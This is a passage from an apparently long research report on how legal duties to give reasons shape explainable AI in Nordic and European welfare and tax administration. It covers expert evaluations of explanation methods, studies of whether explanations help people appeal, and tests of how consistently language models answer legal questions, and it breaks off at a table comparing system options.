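The Danish Public Administration Act requires an authority to state, if necessary, the facts it considered most important. A caseworker can apply that standard to an individual case. An engineer who has to check 500 generated letters needs a question that two testers would answer the same way, such as "Does the letter state how long the doctor expects the illness to last?" That question works for the child with anxiety, whose case depends on duration, but not for the boy with epilepsy, whose case depends on severity.

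Caseworkers can fill some of the gap, because they have seen which letters come back from appeal. But Ankestyrelsen's 2025 check found defective reasons in many refusals, so a team that used existing letters as its standard would copy their faults.

The professions also hesitate for different reasons. Undated slides by NAV, Norway's labour and welfare administration, describe lawyers who "dare not" and technologists who don't know the law. NAV gave this as a reason for joining a regulatory sandbox, where an organisation and the regulator work through a new system's legal problems together.

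### "Obviously unnecessary"

NAV follows up people on sick leave. By week 26 of an absence, it must hold a meeting with the person, the employer and whoever certified the illness, unless the meeting is presumed to be obviously unnecessary. A NAV adviser has to decide by week 17 whether to hold it. NAV suspected it was holding too many of these meetings and built a machine-learning model to predict how long each absence would last. It discussed the model with the Norwegian Data Protection Authority in 2021, and the final report, NAV (2022), describes several problems in turning the law into something an engineer can test.

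The model predicts how long an absence will last, but the legal criterion is whether a meeting is needed. Some pregnant women, for example, may be absent for a long time without needing a meeting, so even a perfect prediction would point to the wrong decision.

Lawyers, caseworkers and technical researchers also have to agree on how to weigh errors. The law makes the meeting the normal case, so NAV treated a missed meeting as a worse mistake than an unnecessary one. An engineer also has to know how much worse. Suppose p is the probability that a meeting is needed, and missing it does c times as much harm as holding an unnecessary one. Skipping the meeting does less expected harm than holding it only if pc < 1 − p, or p < 1/(1 + c). If c is 4, NAV should skip meetings when p is below 20 percent, and if c is 9, below 10 percent. The words "obviously unnecessary" suggest a high c but don't specify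 a number, so somebody has to choose one.

NAV also compared the model's results by sex, age, diagnosis and other characteristics to check whether it treated groups fairly. The equality and discrimination ombud joined the discussion of which groups need protection. Again the engineers got no numerical threshold, because the project concluded that Norwegian law hardly allows anyone to set a tolerable percentage of discrimination.

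In an early design, the adviser would see the prediction with three factors that pointed to a longer absence and three that pointed to a shorter one. She would also see whether the employer and the person on sick leave thought they needed a meeting. She would have no time to read how 100 variables had contributed, so NAV planned to group the variables and select from them. That makes the explanation easier to use but less exact. The NAV report also warns that explanations may start to look standardized, and that advisers may learn little from them over time. If advisers then accept every prediction, decision support would become hidden automation.

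The most serious legal objection in the project concerned the data used to develop the model, not the display. NAV could lawfully use the model to support its decisions, but it was doubtful whether the agency could use the records of people previously on sick leave to develop it. The tool was almost ready for use when NAV entered the sandbox.

### A cycle of drafts and objections

Teams can find such problems earlier by working in rounds. Lawyers derive criteria from the law, engineers build a prototype explanation, experts object to it, and the team changes the criterion or the system. *A Typology of Explanations for Explainability-by-Design* (Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues, 2022) divides the work into requirements, technical design and validation by the people who will use the explanations. It also adds a new role, the legal engineer, who works between the compliance team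 and the engineers and breaks broad legal duties into detailed requirements.

Engineers translate each requirement into information that the system must record. In *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (2022), a data engineer finds out where the system holds the minimum content of every planned explanation. The system must then record that content in a predictable pattern so that software can retrieve it. If a letter must tell Parent A where the municipality got its facts, the system has to store the source and date of each medical statement before anyone drafts the letter.

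An invented round for the boy with epilepsy shows how objections can change both the criteria and the system. The lawyers' first criterion is that the letter must state the decisive facts. The prototype's letter mentions the boy's seizures and his school attendance, then concludes that he is not seriously ill. A caseworker objects that the appeals board would send the letter back because it doesn't explain why attendance counted for more than seizures. The lawyers therefore add the criterion that the letter must explain how the municipality weighed conflicting evidence. The engineers then object that the system has no record of this weighing, so the team adds a field where the caseworker must write her assessment before the software drafts anything.

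The team also has to decide when to stop. Tsakalakis and colleagues used a rule from a general method for building classifications. They would stop once they had examined a representative sample, the latest round had not added, merged or split any category, and the result was concise and comprehensive. Working with partners on loans and school places, they arrived at nine dimensions of explanation, including timing, content and form. A team following this rule may stop too early, because a list can also stop changing when the same people keep looking at the same kind of case.

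### Thirteen kinds of explanation

Several of the same researchers had earlier tried a version of this process with a regulator, the UK Information Commissioner's Office, in a three-month project described in *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2020). They did so because data protection law requires explanations without specifying how to produce them. They invented a lender whose model estimates the probability that a borrower will not repay. The lender automatically rejects applications above 50 percent and approves those up to 20 percent, and a loan officer decides the rest.

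In two workshops, the researchers and the regulator's experts collected questions that people might ask on the basis of their legal rights. They grouped the questions, wrote example answers and identified the data that each answer would need. This produced 13 categories. Eight concern the individual:

- whether the decision was made without a human
- which types of data the lender used
- which types it left out
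- where the data came from
- whether they were accurate
- whether they were up to date
- whether the lender treated similar people alike
- whether a protected characteristic, such as gender, led to the refusal

The other five concern the institution. They cover the system's accuracy, who was responsible for what, how the lender made choices such as the 50 percent threshold, whether the system disadvantages whole groups, and how often anyone checks all this.

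The team then built a demonstrator that writes explanations from the system's audit trail. It covered eight of the 13 categories, according to *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025). The regulator later cited the approach in its guidance as an example of how to explain what happens to data before they reach an opaque model.

None of the 13 categories covers which legal rule decided the case or why the facts did or did not satisfy it. This is understandable because the workshops began with data protection and equality law, and a private lender often has no statutory test to apply. A municipality adopting the list would have to add both points, because they are the core of a refusal letter. The criteria a team chooses therefore depend heavily on the area of law it starts from.

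### What legal experts objected to in a credit model

State and colleagues examined the objection stage in detail. They trained a model on German credit data to refuse customers whose risk score was too high, and asked GDPR experts to assess explanations of its refusals. They contacted about thirty experts, nine of whom completed the questionnaire, and then held six interviews of about half an hour each.

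The experts answered the questionnaire as if they were the bank's legal adviser. They all saw global SHAP, which averages the attribution scores over many customers. Each also saw two of three explanations of the individual refusal: local SHAP (the scores for one customer), counterfactuals from DiCE, and rules from LORE.

| Explanation | Experts | What they could not follow | What they found missing |
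|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | The chart, which one expert would have needed training to interpret and another suspected of being misleading | Anything about this customer, the training data and the final risk percentage |
| Local SHAP | 8 | The chart, which some would have replaced with plain text | Details of the individual features |
| DiCE | 6 | How the method worked and why it had chosen these examples | Help in detecting discrimination |
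| LORE | 4 | The format, although some found the rules fairly clear | How other changes in the customer's circumstances would affect the result |

The experts' most important complaint was that customers could not use the explanations to check whether a refusal was lawful and fair. A small majority thought DiCE would help a customer contest the decision, but not check whether it was lawful. One expert observed that local SHAP could show customers where to inquire further, so they could contest a decision without understanding the explanation.

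Each expert assessed two customers whom the model had classed as high-risk, one correctly and one wrongly. Their answers differed little between the two cases. One expert explained that the information needed is the same whether or not the prediction is correct.

In the interviews, two experts argued strongly for adding a justification to the account of how the model worked, while another thought that explanations are normally meant to convey causes, not lawfulness. Scholarship on the duty to give reasons is divided on the same question, and better charts will not settle it. A team has to agree on the purpose of its explanations before it can judge their quality.

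The experts agreed more on presentation. State and colleagues recommend combining general information about the model with an explanation of the individual decision, and using both charts and plain text. They advise developers to avoid mathematics where possible, to give the reasons behind the decision, and to involve the people who will receive the explanations. Because more information makes an explanation harder to understand, they suggest layers, with a short text first and details for those who want them. They did not build such a version and show it to the experts, so the study ends before the revision stage of the cycle.

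The results come from a small and fairly uniform group of experts, most of them academics whom the researchers found through their own networks. Some of the questions were leading. The researchers also told the experts to assume that the explanations were faithful to the model, which simplified the study but meant that it did not examine faithfulness.

### Four lawyers and twelve pilot decisions

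Lawyers can also disagree about a criterion they wrote themselves. Namazov and colleagues needed rules for judging the passages behind a model's predictions before they could run the human rights study, in which lawyers rejected most of those passages. They found little guidance in earlier research, so four legal experts wrote their own. The four labelled three decisions independently, met to discuss their differences and revised the guidelines. They repeated this in three more rounds, with four, two and three new decisions.

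One problem was deciding when a passage "supports" the conclusion that a state violated someone's rights, because a passage can make a violation more likely without coming close to proving it. The experts agreed to count any support, however weak, and to ask separately whether the passages are enough to establish a violation.

The other rules in the guidelines suggest what else was difficult. An expert must normally take a passage at face value but may look up whom a pronoun refers to or how the text defines a term elsewhere. A passage that contains the main point counts even if it includes irrelevant words, unless the rest of the sentence would cancel its apparent support. A municipality would need similar rules. Suppose software marks the words "takes part in most lessons" in the school's report on the boy with epilepsy, but the sentence continues "when an assistant sits beside him". Without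 a rule, one lawyer might accept the passage and another reject it.

After the pilots, the experts judged passages from five further decisions, spending about an hour on each decision. A majority vote settled the label for each passage. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa but works for more than two judges:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.73 for passages extracted with MaRC and 0.53 for those extracted with ISR.

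The majority found that only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages (8 percent) and 8 of ISR's 170 (5 percent) supported a violation. If the individual votes were divided in about the same proportions, Dₑ was roughly 0.15 for MaRC and 0.09 for ISR, and any two experts would have disagreed on about 4 percent of the passages in each set. That is a lot of disagreement given how few passages were supportive. The experts agreed easily about the many useless fragments, but much less about the few passages that might have helped.

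The researchers eventually dropped this criterion because a single passage showed very little about the outcome. They also dropped a test of whether the passages would be enough for someone who had read the whole decision.

### Criteria first, prototypes second

LEXplain, the project in Bergen and Copenhagen, plans to go through the whole cycle with public authorities. It runs from 2025 to 2028 with funding from the Research Council of Norway, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Explainability requirements for AI used in legal decision-making (LEXplain)*. Henrik Palmer Olsen leads the project. He and his colleagues have argued that the duty to give reasons covers only justification.

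The University of Bergen's *About LEXplain* describes three overlapping streams of research. In one, lawyers extract criteria for what makes reasons good from legislation, court rulings, legal scholarship and the practice of Norway's parliamentary ombudsman. They want to establish what an authority must explain, how it can do so, and why this matters under the rule of law. They will then use the criteria to examine real decisions. The project concentrates on tax and welfare because these fields produce so many decisions.

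In the next stream, researchers build prototypes of hybrid systems, which combine language models with explicit legal knowledge and past cases. They use the criteria to identify what needs improving. In the remaining stream, researchers interview caseworkers in the Danish and Norwegian tax and welfare administrations about how they understand the duty to give reasons and how they fulfil it day to day. The interviews are meant to show what kind of workplace the systems would be used in.

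This order keeps the lawyers from basing the criteria on what a prototype happens to produce. However, the caseworkers are involved mainly in the implementation stream. If the lawyers settle the criteria before the interviews, they may learn too late that a requirement is unworkable, or that caseworkers routinely explain something that no statute mentions. The streams overlap, so the project has a chance to avoid this.

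The project's first draft paper, "Architectures of Legal Justification and XAI for Legal Decision-Making", met objections when Olsen presented it at a workshop described in the University of Bergen's *LEXplain kick-off in Paris*. Pierre Brunet, a legal theorist, questioned the term "justificatory explanations". Raphaëlle Xenidis argued that justification also involves explaining the wider social and legal context, not only how the decision process was programmed. Participants liked the idea of demanding better reasons in more complex cases, but Mathilde Cohen's contribution led to a debate about what "quality" means.

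Cohen returned to the problem in a talk on what makes a reason good enough, at the project's opening conference in December 2025. The programme in the University of Bergen's *LEXplain Explained* also included a discussion of how far AI has come in supporting caseworkers who exercise discretion in large numbers of cases.

### Who has the last word?

When a project team agrees on criteria, it is predicting what appeal bodies and courts would accept, because only they can make a binding decision on whether a letter satisfies the law. They usually decide long after the team has built the system, and only in cases that someone appeals.

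A regulator's help does not remove this uncertainty. The Norwegian Data Protection Authority's *NAV* states that the conclusions of a sandbox project are neither binding decisions nor prior approval. Participants may ignore the advice, and NAV remained responsible for the legality of its model. A regulator that has helped to design an explanation may also later have to judge a complaint about it, and may find it harder to be critical. *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation* (Paul and Åm, 2025) studies how the Norwegian sandbox, which takes four projects a year, affects the regulator's role.

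When lawyers disagree and no court has ruled, a team can settle the matter by discussion, by vote or by both. The four human rights experts discussed their differences until they agreed on guidelines, then decided individual passages by majority vote. State and colleagues had one legal and one technical researcher code the experts' answers separately and then agree on an interpretation. Discussion can show that two people meant different things by the same word. A vote is faster but doesn't show the minority's reasons, and a panel of four also needs a rule for ties.

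The minority's reasons are useful to an authority. Suppose three of four lawyers accept a type of refusal letter, and the fourth thinks that it fails to answer the parent's arguments. A majority vote would make the letter acceptable, but a member of the appeals board may later agree with the fourth lawyer. The municipality could record the dissent and see whether an extra sentence would satisfy all four. If the lawyers disagree about what the statute means, an extra sentence will not help, and the municipality should follow the stricter reading until the board or a court decides, because a wrong guess would harm the families.

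The caseworker needs the power to reject a letter that meets every criterion, because she is responsible for the decision and may know something about the family that the criteria do not cover.

### When criteria drift toward what the tool can produce

In each round of the cycle, a team can respond to an objection by improving the system or relaxing the criterion, and relaxing the criterion is usually easier. A municipality that began by requiring the real reason for a refusal might, after several rounds, accept "the main factors", and later "three factors", because that is what the software displays. The final criterion would then fall short of the law, even though each step could seem sensible.

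The documented projects show how requirements could start to narrow, although none proves that they did. NAV had good practical reasons to select a few factors from 100 variables, but three on each side may not include the one that matters legally. Huynh and colleagues' demonstrator covered eight categories, and another developer could easily treat those eight as the full list. The experts in the credit study could criticize only the four kinds of explanation they saw, so they mostly asked for better versions of those. Tsakalakis and colleagues warn that drawing up requirements often narrows them.

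The human rights study illustrates the difference between drift and honest revision. Dropping a criterion that more than 90 percent of the software's passages had failed looks suspicious, but Namazov and colleagues gave a legal reason, described the criterion and the results in their paper, and kept two other criteria that most of the passages also failed. Readers can therefore see that the software still did poorly after the change.

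An authority could make the same openness a rule. Its lawyers would write the criteria before seeing any output, and nobody could change a criterion without recording the legal reason and who approved it. Criteria that the system cannot meet would stay on the list, marked as work for the caseworker. The authority could also mix good letters by experienced caseworkers in with the generated ones and have the lawyers judge them all without knowing which are which. If a revised criterion lets more generated letters pass but no longer separates the good human letters from deliberately weakened copies of them, the team has made the test easier without improving the explanations.

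## Do explanations help officials and the people affected?

A letter can meet every criterion that a project team agrees on and still not help the parent who receives it. Researchers therefore have to study the people who read explanations, and the results depend on what they measure. Some studies test understanding (whether people understand how a system or decision works). Others measure trust (whether people are willing to rely on the system) or accuracy (whether they make correct decisions with its help). The duty to give reasons depends most on successful challenge, meaning that people get wrong decisions about them corrected. An explanation can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another.

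### What do affected people want to know?

In *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 people to study how well they understood a system that was explained to them. Austria's employment service had planned to use the system to rate jobseekers' chances as high, medium or low. All participants saw a flow chart about a fictional jobseeker. Some read written comments on it, some used an interactive version, and others talked it through with a researcher. Participants then described the system in their own words and discussed whether it was fair, which is a more demanding test than asking people whether they understood. They could generally give a view on fairness, but the detail and quality of their arguments varied with their understanding.

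In a later study, *Information That Matters*, the same group reversed the roles (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024). They recruited 24 people from a job agency and an apartment complex where mostly retirees live. Each person considered one system, either one that predicts employment or a health wristband for elderly people in care, and had to decide whether an institution should adopt it. Participants could question a researcher in two 15-minute rounds, and in the second they had a list of typical questions to help them.

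Participants became more confident in their decisions, but their understanding did not increase as much. They had trouble finding the information they needed and judging how much they had understood, and some tried to leave the understanding to someone else. Participants reported their own confidence and understanding, so the study did not measure how much they learned.

Participants who thought the system was high-risk wanted to know why the institution was introducing it, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked. Kolářová and Schmude suggest this may be because people treat such systems as "hand puppets" of the institution behind them. If so, giving the most worried applicants attribution scores will not answer their questions about what the municipality is trying to do and whether it is right.

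### Explanations that discourage appeals

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third no explanation. The results appear in the ResponseSource press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (10 November 2026).

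On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. These shifts are considerable, but the release gives no standard deviations, so it is unclear how large they are relative to the ordinary differences between people. The experiment measured trust and intentions in an imagined situation, not understanding or real appeals.

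A general explanation of how an AI works lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as an explanation of the recommendation did (0.93). The general explanation contains nothing about whether the court decided a particular case correctly, so most of the drop probably did not come from people checking the ruling and finding it sound. The researchers' analysis points to respect, which accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the relationship between explanations and trust. People apparently trusted the process more because the court had made the effort to explain it.

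This effect is welcome when the ruling is right, because the losing party accepts a lawful decision and avoids a pointless appeal, and the court gains legitimacy. But when the ruling is wrong, it makes the person who most needs to appeal less likely to do so, which defeats the purpose of giving reasons. This is a real danger in welfare law, where many appeals succeed.

An authority cannot tell these effects apart by counting appeals. Suppose a municipality refuses 1,000 applications, 100 of them wrongly, and a fifth of all the families appeal. The board receives 200 appeals and, if it makes no mistakes, corrects 20 decisions. The municipality then tries two new kinds of letter:

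| Letter | Appeals against the 900 correct refusals | Appeals against the 100 wrong refusals | All appeals | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old letter | 180 | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| Reassuring letter | 135 | 15 | 150 | 10% |
| Informative letter | 90 | 50 | 140 | 36% |

Both new letters reduce the number of appeals, and both might raise trust. But compared with the old letter, the reassuring one leaves five more families without money they are entitled to, while the informative one helps 30 more families. A rising success rate on appeal can therefore be a sign that an authority's explanations have improved, even if the authority might find it embarrassing.

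Respect still matters in itself. In a University of Amsterdam (2026) interview about AI in court, the interviewee argues that excluding people from a process they cannot follow shows a lack of respect. The interviewee also warns that people cannot contest errors they cannot detect, for instance when a welfare system reduces them to factors they don't know about. The Dublin results suggest that an authority could address the lack of respect without helping people detect errors.

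In a case study of predictive policing, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) compared several types of explanation and found no effect on any measure of appropriate trust, meaning trust that is deserved. The type of explanation accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation. Participants still rated visual and hybrid explanations as more useful than none, and those who found the explanations useful tended to trust the system more. Measuring only usefulness and trust would therefore have made the explanations look successful.

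### Do explanations help officials catch errors?

Caseworkers have to follow good advice and reject bad advice, so an experiment on accuracy must report the two separately. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports both, though its participants were not caseworkers. When the AI was right, explanations in ordinary language raised the share of advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. When it was wrong, people corrected it in 40.0 percent of cases without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to the paper, these results do not establish that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, because a direct comparison of the two effects found no reliable difference.

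If these rates apply to 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right, officials without explanations follow 629 right recommendations and correct 40 wrong ones, so they decide 669 cases correctly. With explanations, they follow 671 and correct 38, which makes 709. Accuracy rises by four percentage points, but officials still fail to correct about 60 of the 100 errors. If those errors are wrongful refusals, explanations do not increase the number of families whose refusals are corrected.

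The estimate for wrong advice is also imprecise. Its confidence interval corresponds to a correction rate of roughly 32 to 44 percent with explanations, so a modest benefit remains possible. Real caseworkers might do better because they know the law and the usual weaknesses of a medical statement, or worse if they have ten minutes for each file.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which text explanations supporting the AI's answer caused people to rely on it too much. Readers tended to believe long, plausible explanations without closely checking whether they were accurate or logical. A language model produces this kind of text when it recommends a refusal and gives reasons for it. The paper's hypothesis is that supporting explanations help more when a user's trust is low, because a sceptical reader will examine them critically and may stop dismissing sound advice.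 If this is right, a municipality should not show the same explanation to every caseworker in every case.

Explanations may also help more if they describe a system's weaknesses instead of defending its output. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that such explanations made decisions fairer in an experiment on parole. Fairness is different from accuracy in individual cases, but it is the relevant outcome for the postcode problem. A caseworker who knows that a classifier scores one district too low has a reason to distrust a low score from there, which an argument about the boy's school attendance would not give her. She could use error rates in the same way, and the English duty to inquire may require a council to obtain them anyway.

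### Problems outside the model

Some faults in the organisations where officials work have little to do with how well anyone explains a score. In 2019 the Swedish government decided that the public employment service should use a statistical tool to assess jobseekers more consistently and accurately, and so use resources more efficiently. De Fine Licht, Berman and Carlsson (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in the public sector*, assessed the resulting decision-support system against criteria that included interpretability, accountability and fairness. They concluded that both managers and staff needed to know more about AI. The study examined the system and the agency, but did not test experimentally whether explanations made caseworkers more accurate.

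In *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, Berman then analysed the language of the rationales for employment support decisions from the jobseekers' perspective, to see how far the system lets people understand the basis of a decision and appeal or take other action. This kind of analysis can show whether a text contains what a reader would need, but not whether real readers understand it or win their appeals. It can still expose serious defects, such as a rationale that gives a jobseeker only the conclusion that she is "too far away from the job market", with no fact she could dispute or rule she could look up.

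Researchers at Delft University of Technology studied such problems in a fraud detection model that the city of Rotterdam had used to help select welfare recipients for re-examination. The model prompted 22 percent of the city's fraud investigations in 2019, and Rotterdam retired it in 2021. Journalists later found that it had disproportionately selected people from vulnerable groups. The Delft study, *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026), used public documents to map how the model, the officials and the recipients affected one another. It then applied a safety engineering method that looks for ways a whole system can become unsafe even if no single component breaks.

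They identified five hazards and considered whether explanation methods could reduce each one, generously assuming that the explanations were faithful and meaningful. They concluded that the methods could reasonably address only two. Their discussion suggests that these are officials' misreading of the results and the handling of complaints.

| Hazard | What could go wrong | What explanation methods could do |
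|---|---|---|
| Poor data | The model learns from biased or inappropriate information | Prompt officials to reconsider the data, but not decide which information is legitimate |
| Misread results | Officials don't know when to overrule the model | Reveal some of its logic and some vulnerable groups |
| Secrecy | Recipients don't learn that a model selected them | Nothing until the city tells them |
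| Late complaints | Recipients depend on the money and hesitate to complain | Suggest what people could change, and encourage complaints |
| Repeated investigations | The model keeps selecting people whom officials have already cleared | Nothing useful, because the city has to change the selection procedure |

Even the two more promising hazards were difficult. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, which can form 49,455 pairs, so officials could examine only a small part of how they interacted. One algorithm produced counterfactuals that changed up to 70 of the 315 at once, which no recipient could act on. A simpler model would not have solved the problem, since few people could follow even a transparent formula with 315 terms.

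The Delft study measured none of the four outcomes because nobody used the explanations. It is a reasoned analysis of one city's system, and Buszydlik and colleagues warn that other systems may have different hazards. But its point about secrecy applies widely, because people will not ask about a model they do not know exists.

### Helping people to challenge a decision

Many people who receive an unfavourable decision take it to a social counsellor, who knows the procedure and can read the letter calmly. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with counsellors to design an interface for understanding and contesting the results of a welfare fraud detection system. They studied what information counsellors need, turned those needs into requirements, and then built and evaluated simple and more realistic versions.

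The counsellors prioritised information about the procedure and tools for exploring how the model's prediction changes. They wanted short, simple explanations that took account of how a client might feel on reading them. The explanations helped them identify possible grounds for a challenge and talk to the client, but a human remained crucial to the process. These findings concern understanding and usability, and do not show that clients with such a counsellor win more often.

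Studies disagree on whether explanations prompt people to object. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, describe an earlier study in which explanations made people feel better informed but did not lead them to question the decision process. In another study they describe, counterfactual explanations led participants to challenge the system because these explanations revealed inconsistencies in how it worked. The content of the explanations may account for the difference, since an inconsistency gives people something specific to object to.

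Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues also interviewed 14 experts in AI regulation about a model that France's family benefits agency uses to predict welfare fraud. The model covers 13 million households, and the agency investigates about 100,000 flagged households a year. The experts distinguished individual challenges from collective ones, and challenges in court from those made outside it. They stressed that explanations and rights to contest decisions will not be effective if the policy behind a system is flawed.

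Hardly anyone has measured whether challenges succeed. *Artificial intelligence and justice* (Nuffield Foundation, 2026) reviews the British evidence across administrative, civil and family justice. According to Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, the review found that authorities measure how efficiently AI works in the justice system, but not whether it helps people deal with their legal problems.

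An authority could measure how the explanation in a refusal letter affects whether wrongly refused families appeal by sending each family one of two versions at random. After the deadline for appeals, independent lawyers would review all the refusals without knowing which version each family had received. The authority would compare how many of the wrongly refused families in each group had appealed, and would reopen the cases of those who had not. The lawyers could not review the cases earlier, because the authority would then have to correct the errors at once and nobody would need to appeal.

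Such a trial has to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two appeal rates at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs approximately

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

wrongly refused families, where p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. If the better letter raises the rate from 20 to 30 percent, n is 16 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.01, or 300. With one refusal in ten wrong, the trial would need 6,000 refusals in total. A national tax or welfare agency could run it within its ordinary work, but most municipalities would have to pool their cases.

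## How do the requirements shape the choice of language model?

The laws discussed so far limit the choice of language model only indirectly. None of them prescribes a particular kind of model, but an authority can give only the explanations that its model allows. How much the laws limit the choice depends on whether the authority must explain the model or only justify the decision.

If a legal justification is enough, the authority can use nearly any model, including the most capable hosted ones. It must then put its effort into review. Caseworkers need time to read the file, the system has to record their reasons before it drafts anything, and someone has to check that the caseworkers catch errors. If the authority must also explain how the model arrived at its output, it needs a model that is simple enough to read or one whose parameters it can inspect, which suppliers of hosted models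 rarely allow.

A middle position requires the authority to know which facts influence the output, but not how the calculations work. The authority can test a fact, such as the postcode, by changing it in an application and running the model again, even if the model is hosted. The result is easy to interpret only if the model always gives the same answer to the same application, and many models do not.

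### From legal criteria to model properties

The criteria for adequate reasons and the rules on data protection and appeals require seven properties, some of the model and others of how the authority runs it.

| Property | What the authority needs it for |
|---|---|
| Access to parameters and gradients | Finding out what drove a score, if the law requires it to explain the model |
| A fixed version | Showing an appeal body the same model that contributed to the decision, and relying on earlier tests |
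| Repeatable outputs | Telling the effect of a changed fact from chance |
| Logs | Proving which documents, instructions and settings the model received |
| Known training data | Looking for outdated law and for patterns from unlawful old decisions |
| Competence in the national language and law | Naming the right condition and explaining clearly how it applies to the facts |
| Local hosting | Keeping health files in-house, and giving a court access to the model without asking a supplier |

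Several explanation methods, such as the influence scores for past cases, need gradients, which a hosted service normally doesn't return.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. A municipality that downloads a model has a fixed version, because nobody else can change the file on its server, but it usually doesn't learn which texts the developer used for training. A fixed version also goes out of date. A model trained before August 2025 was not trained on the definition of long-term illness in that month's executive order, so the municipality has to supply the current text with every request.

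### Why identical requests can get different answers

A language model's answers to the same input can vary partly by design, because the software usually picks each token with some element of chance. Users can sometimes switch this off by setting the "temperature" to 0, which makes the software always pick the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the answers can still differ. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. A computer that calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the software adds numbers. Parent A's file can therefore produce slightly different probabilities depending on how busy the service is. If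 two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

A language model can reach different legal conclusions when asked the same question repeatedly. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested this with 500 US appeal cases in which one judge had dissented. A language model summarized the facts and both sides' arguments under changed names, and three models were then asked who should win, 20 times per question and at temperature 0. Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them, and the answers differed because they gave different weight to the same arguments.

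Those models are long out of date, but current ones also vary in their answers to the same request. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) gave models public documents about a medical device and a requirement that the device had to meet. The models had to answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", with a reason and quotations. This resembles checking an application against a statute. Suzuki sent 70 such requests five times on each of two days to seven models, each through two commercial services. Of these 14 combinations, 12 changed their answer to at least one request. The table shows how many of the 70 requests received differing answers across the five runs on the first day.

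| Model and service | Answer | Cited passages | Any part of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, Suzuki's own server | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure OpenAI | 18 | 25 | 70 |

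The evidence that a model cited usually varied more than its answer, so two runs could agree on a refusal but give different grounds for it. Eight of the 14 combinations rejected temperature 0, and four accepted the setting but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model that ran at temperature 0 without writing preliminary steps, and its stability depended on which company's service delivered it. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave stable answers within each day, but one or two of them had changed by the next day under the same model identifier. A municipality that tested it for a single day would have thought its answers completely stable.

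Gemma, an open-weight model, was stable because Suzuki used a server setting that keeps the order of additions the same however many requests arrive. Each request produced the same output every time, across 700 outputs over two days. With the setting off and eight requests running at a time, the text varied on 58 of the 70 requests and the answer on 5. The setting made the run 18 percent slower.

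*LLM Output Drift* (2025) recommends small models for regulated work, because models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were fully consistent on financial tasks, while a model with 120 billion was 12.5 percent consistent. Suzuki found that the same 31-billion-parameter model was stable or unstable depending on one server setting, which suggests that the server may matter more than model size. However, Suzuki did not test a 120-billion-parameter model this way, and one of the smaller open-weight models did not work with the stable setting.

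Outputs can also change with the hardware, as Suzuki and *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) report. A municipality that replaces its processors may no longer be able to reproduce an old recommendation, so it should keep each recommendation in the case file, along with the model version and settings.

Random variation is a particular problem in tests for bias. Through OpenAI's own service, GPT-6 Luna gave different answers in two identical runs about 10 percent of the time. If a municipality changed the postcode in 1,000 files and ran each version once, a model that varied this much would give different recommendations for about 100 of them, even if it ignored postcodes. The municipality would also have to run the unchanged files twice and check whether changing the postcode alters more recommendations than repetition alone.

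A repeatable answer is not necessarily a good one. If a model recommends refusing the boy with epilepsy in 14 of 20 runs, a perfectly repeatable version would give the same recommendation every time, and nobody would notice how uncertain it was. The municipality could instead run each file several times and send those with conflicting recommendations to a senior caseworker. Conflicting recommendations would be only a rough guide to which cases are legally close, because the three models Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested gave inconsistent answers to mostly different questions. Only 24 of the 500 questions produced inconsistent answers from all three.

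### Five options compared

An authority can choose among five broad types of system. A frontier model is one of the most capable on the market.

| Option | Explanation methods it permits | Repeatability and version | Confidential files | Main weakness |
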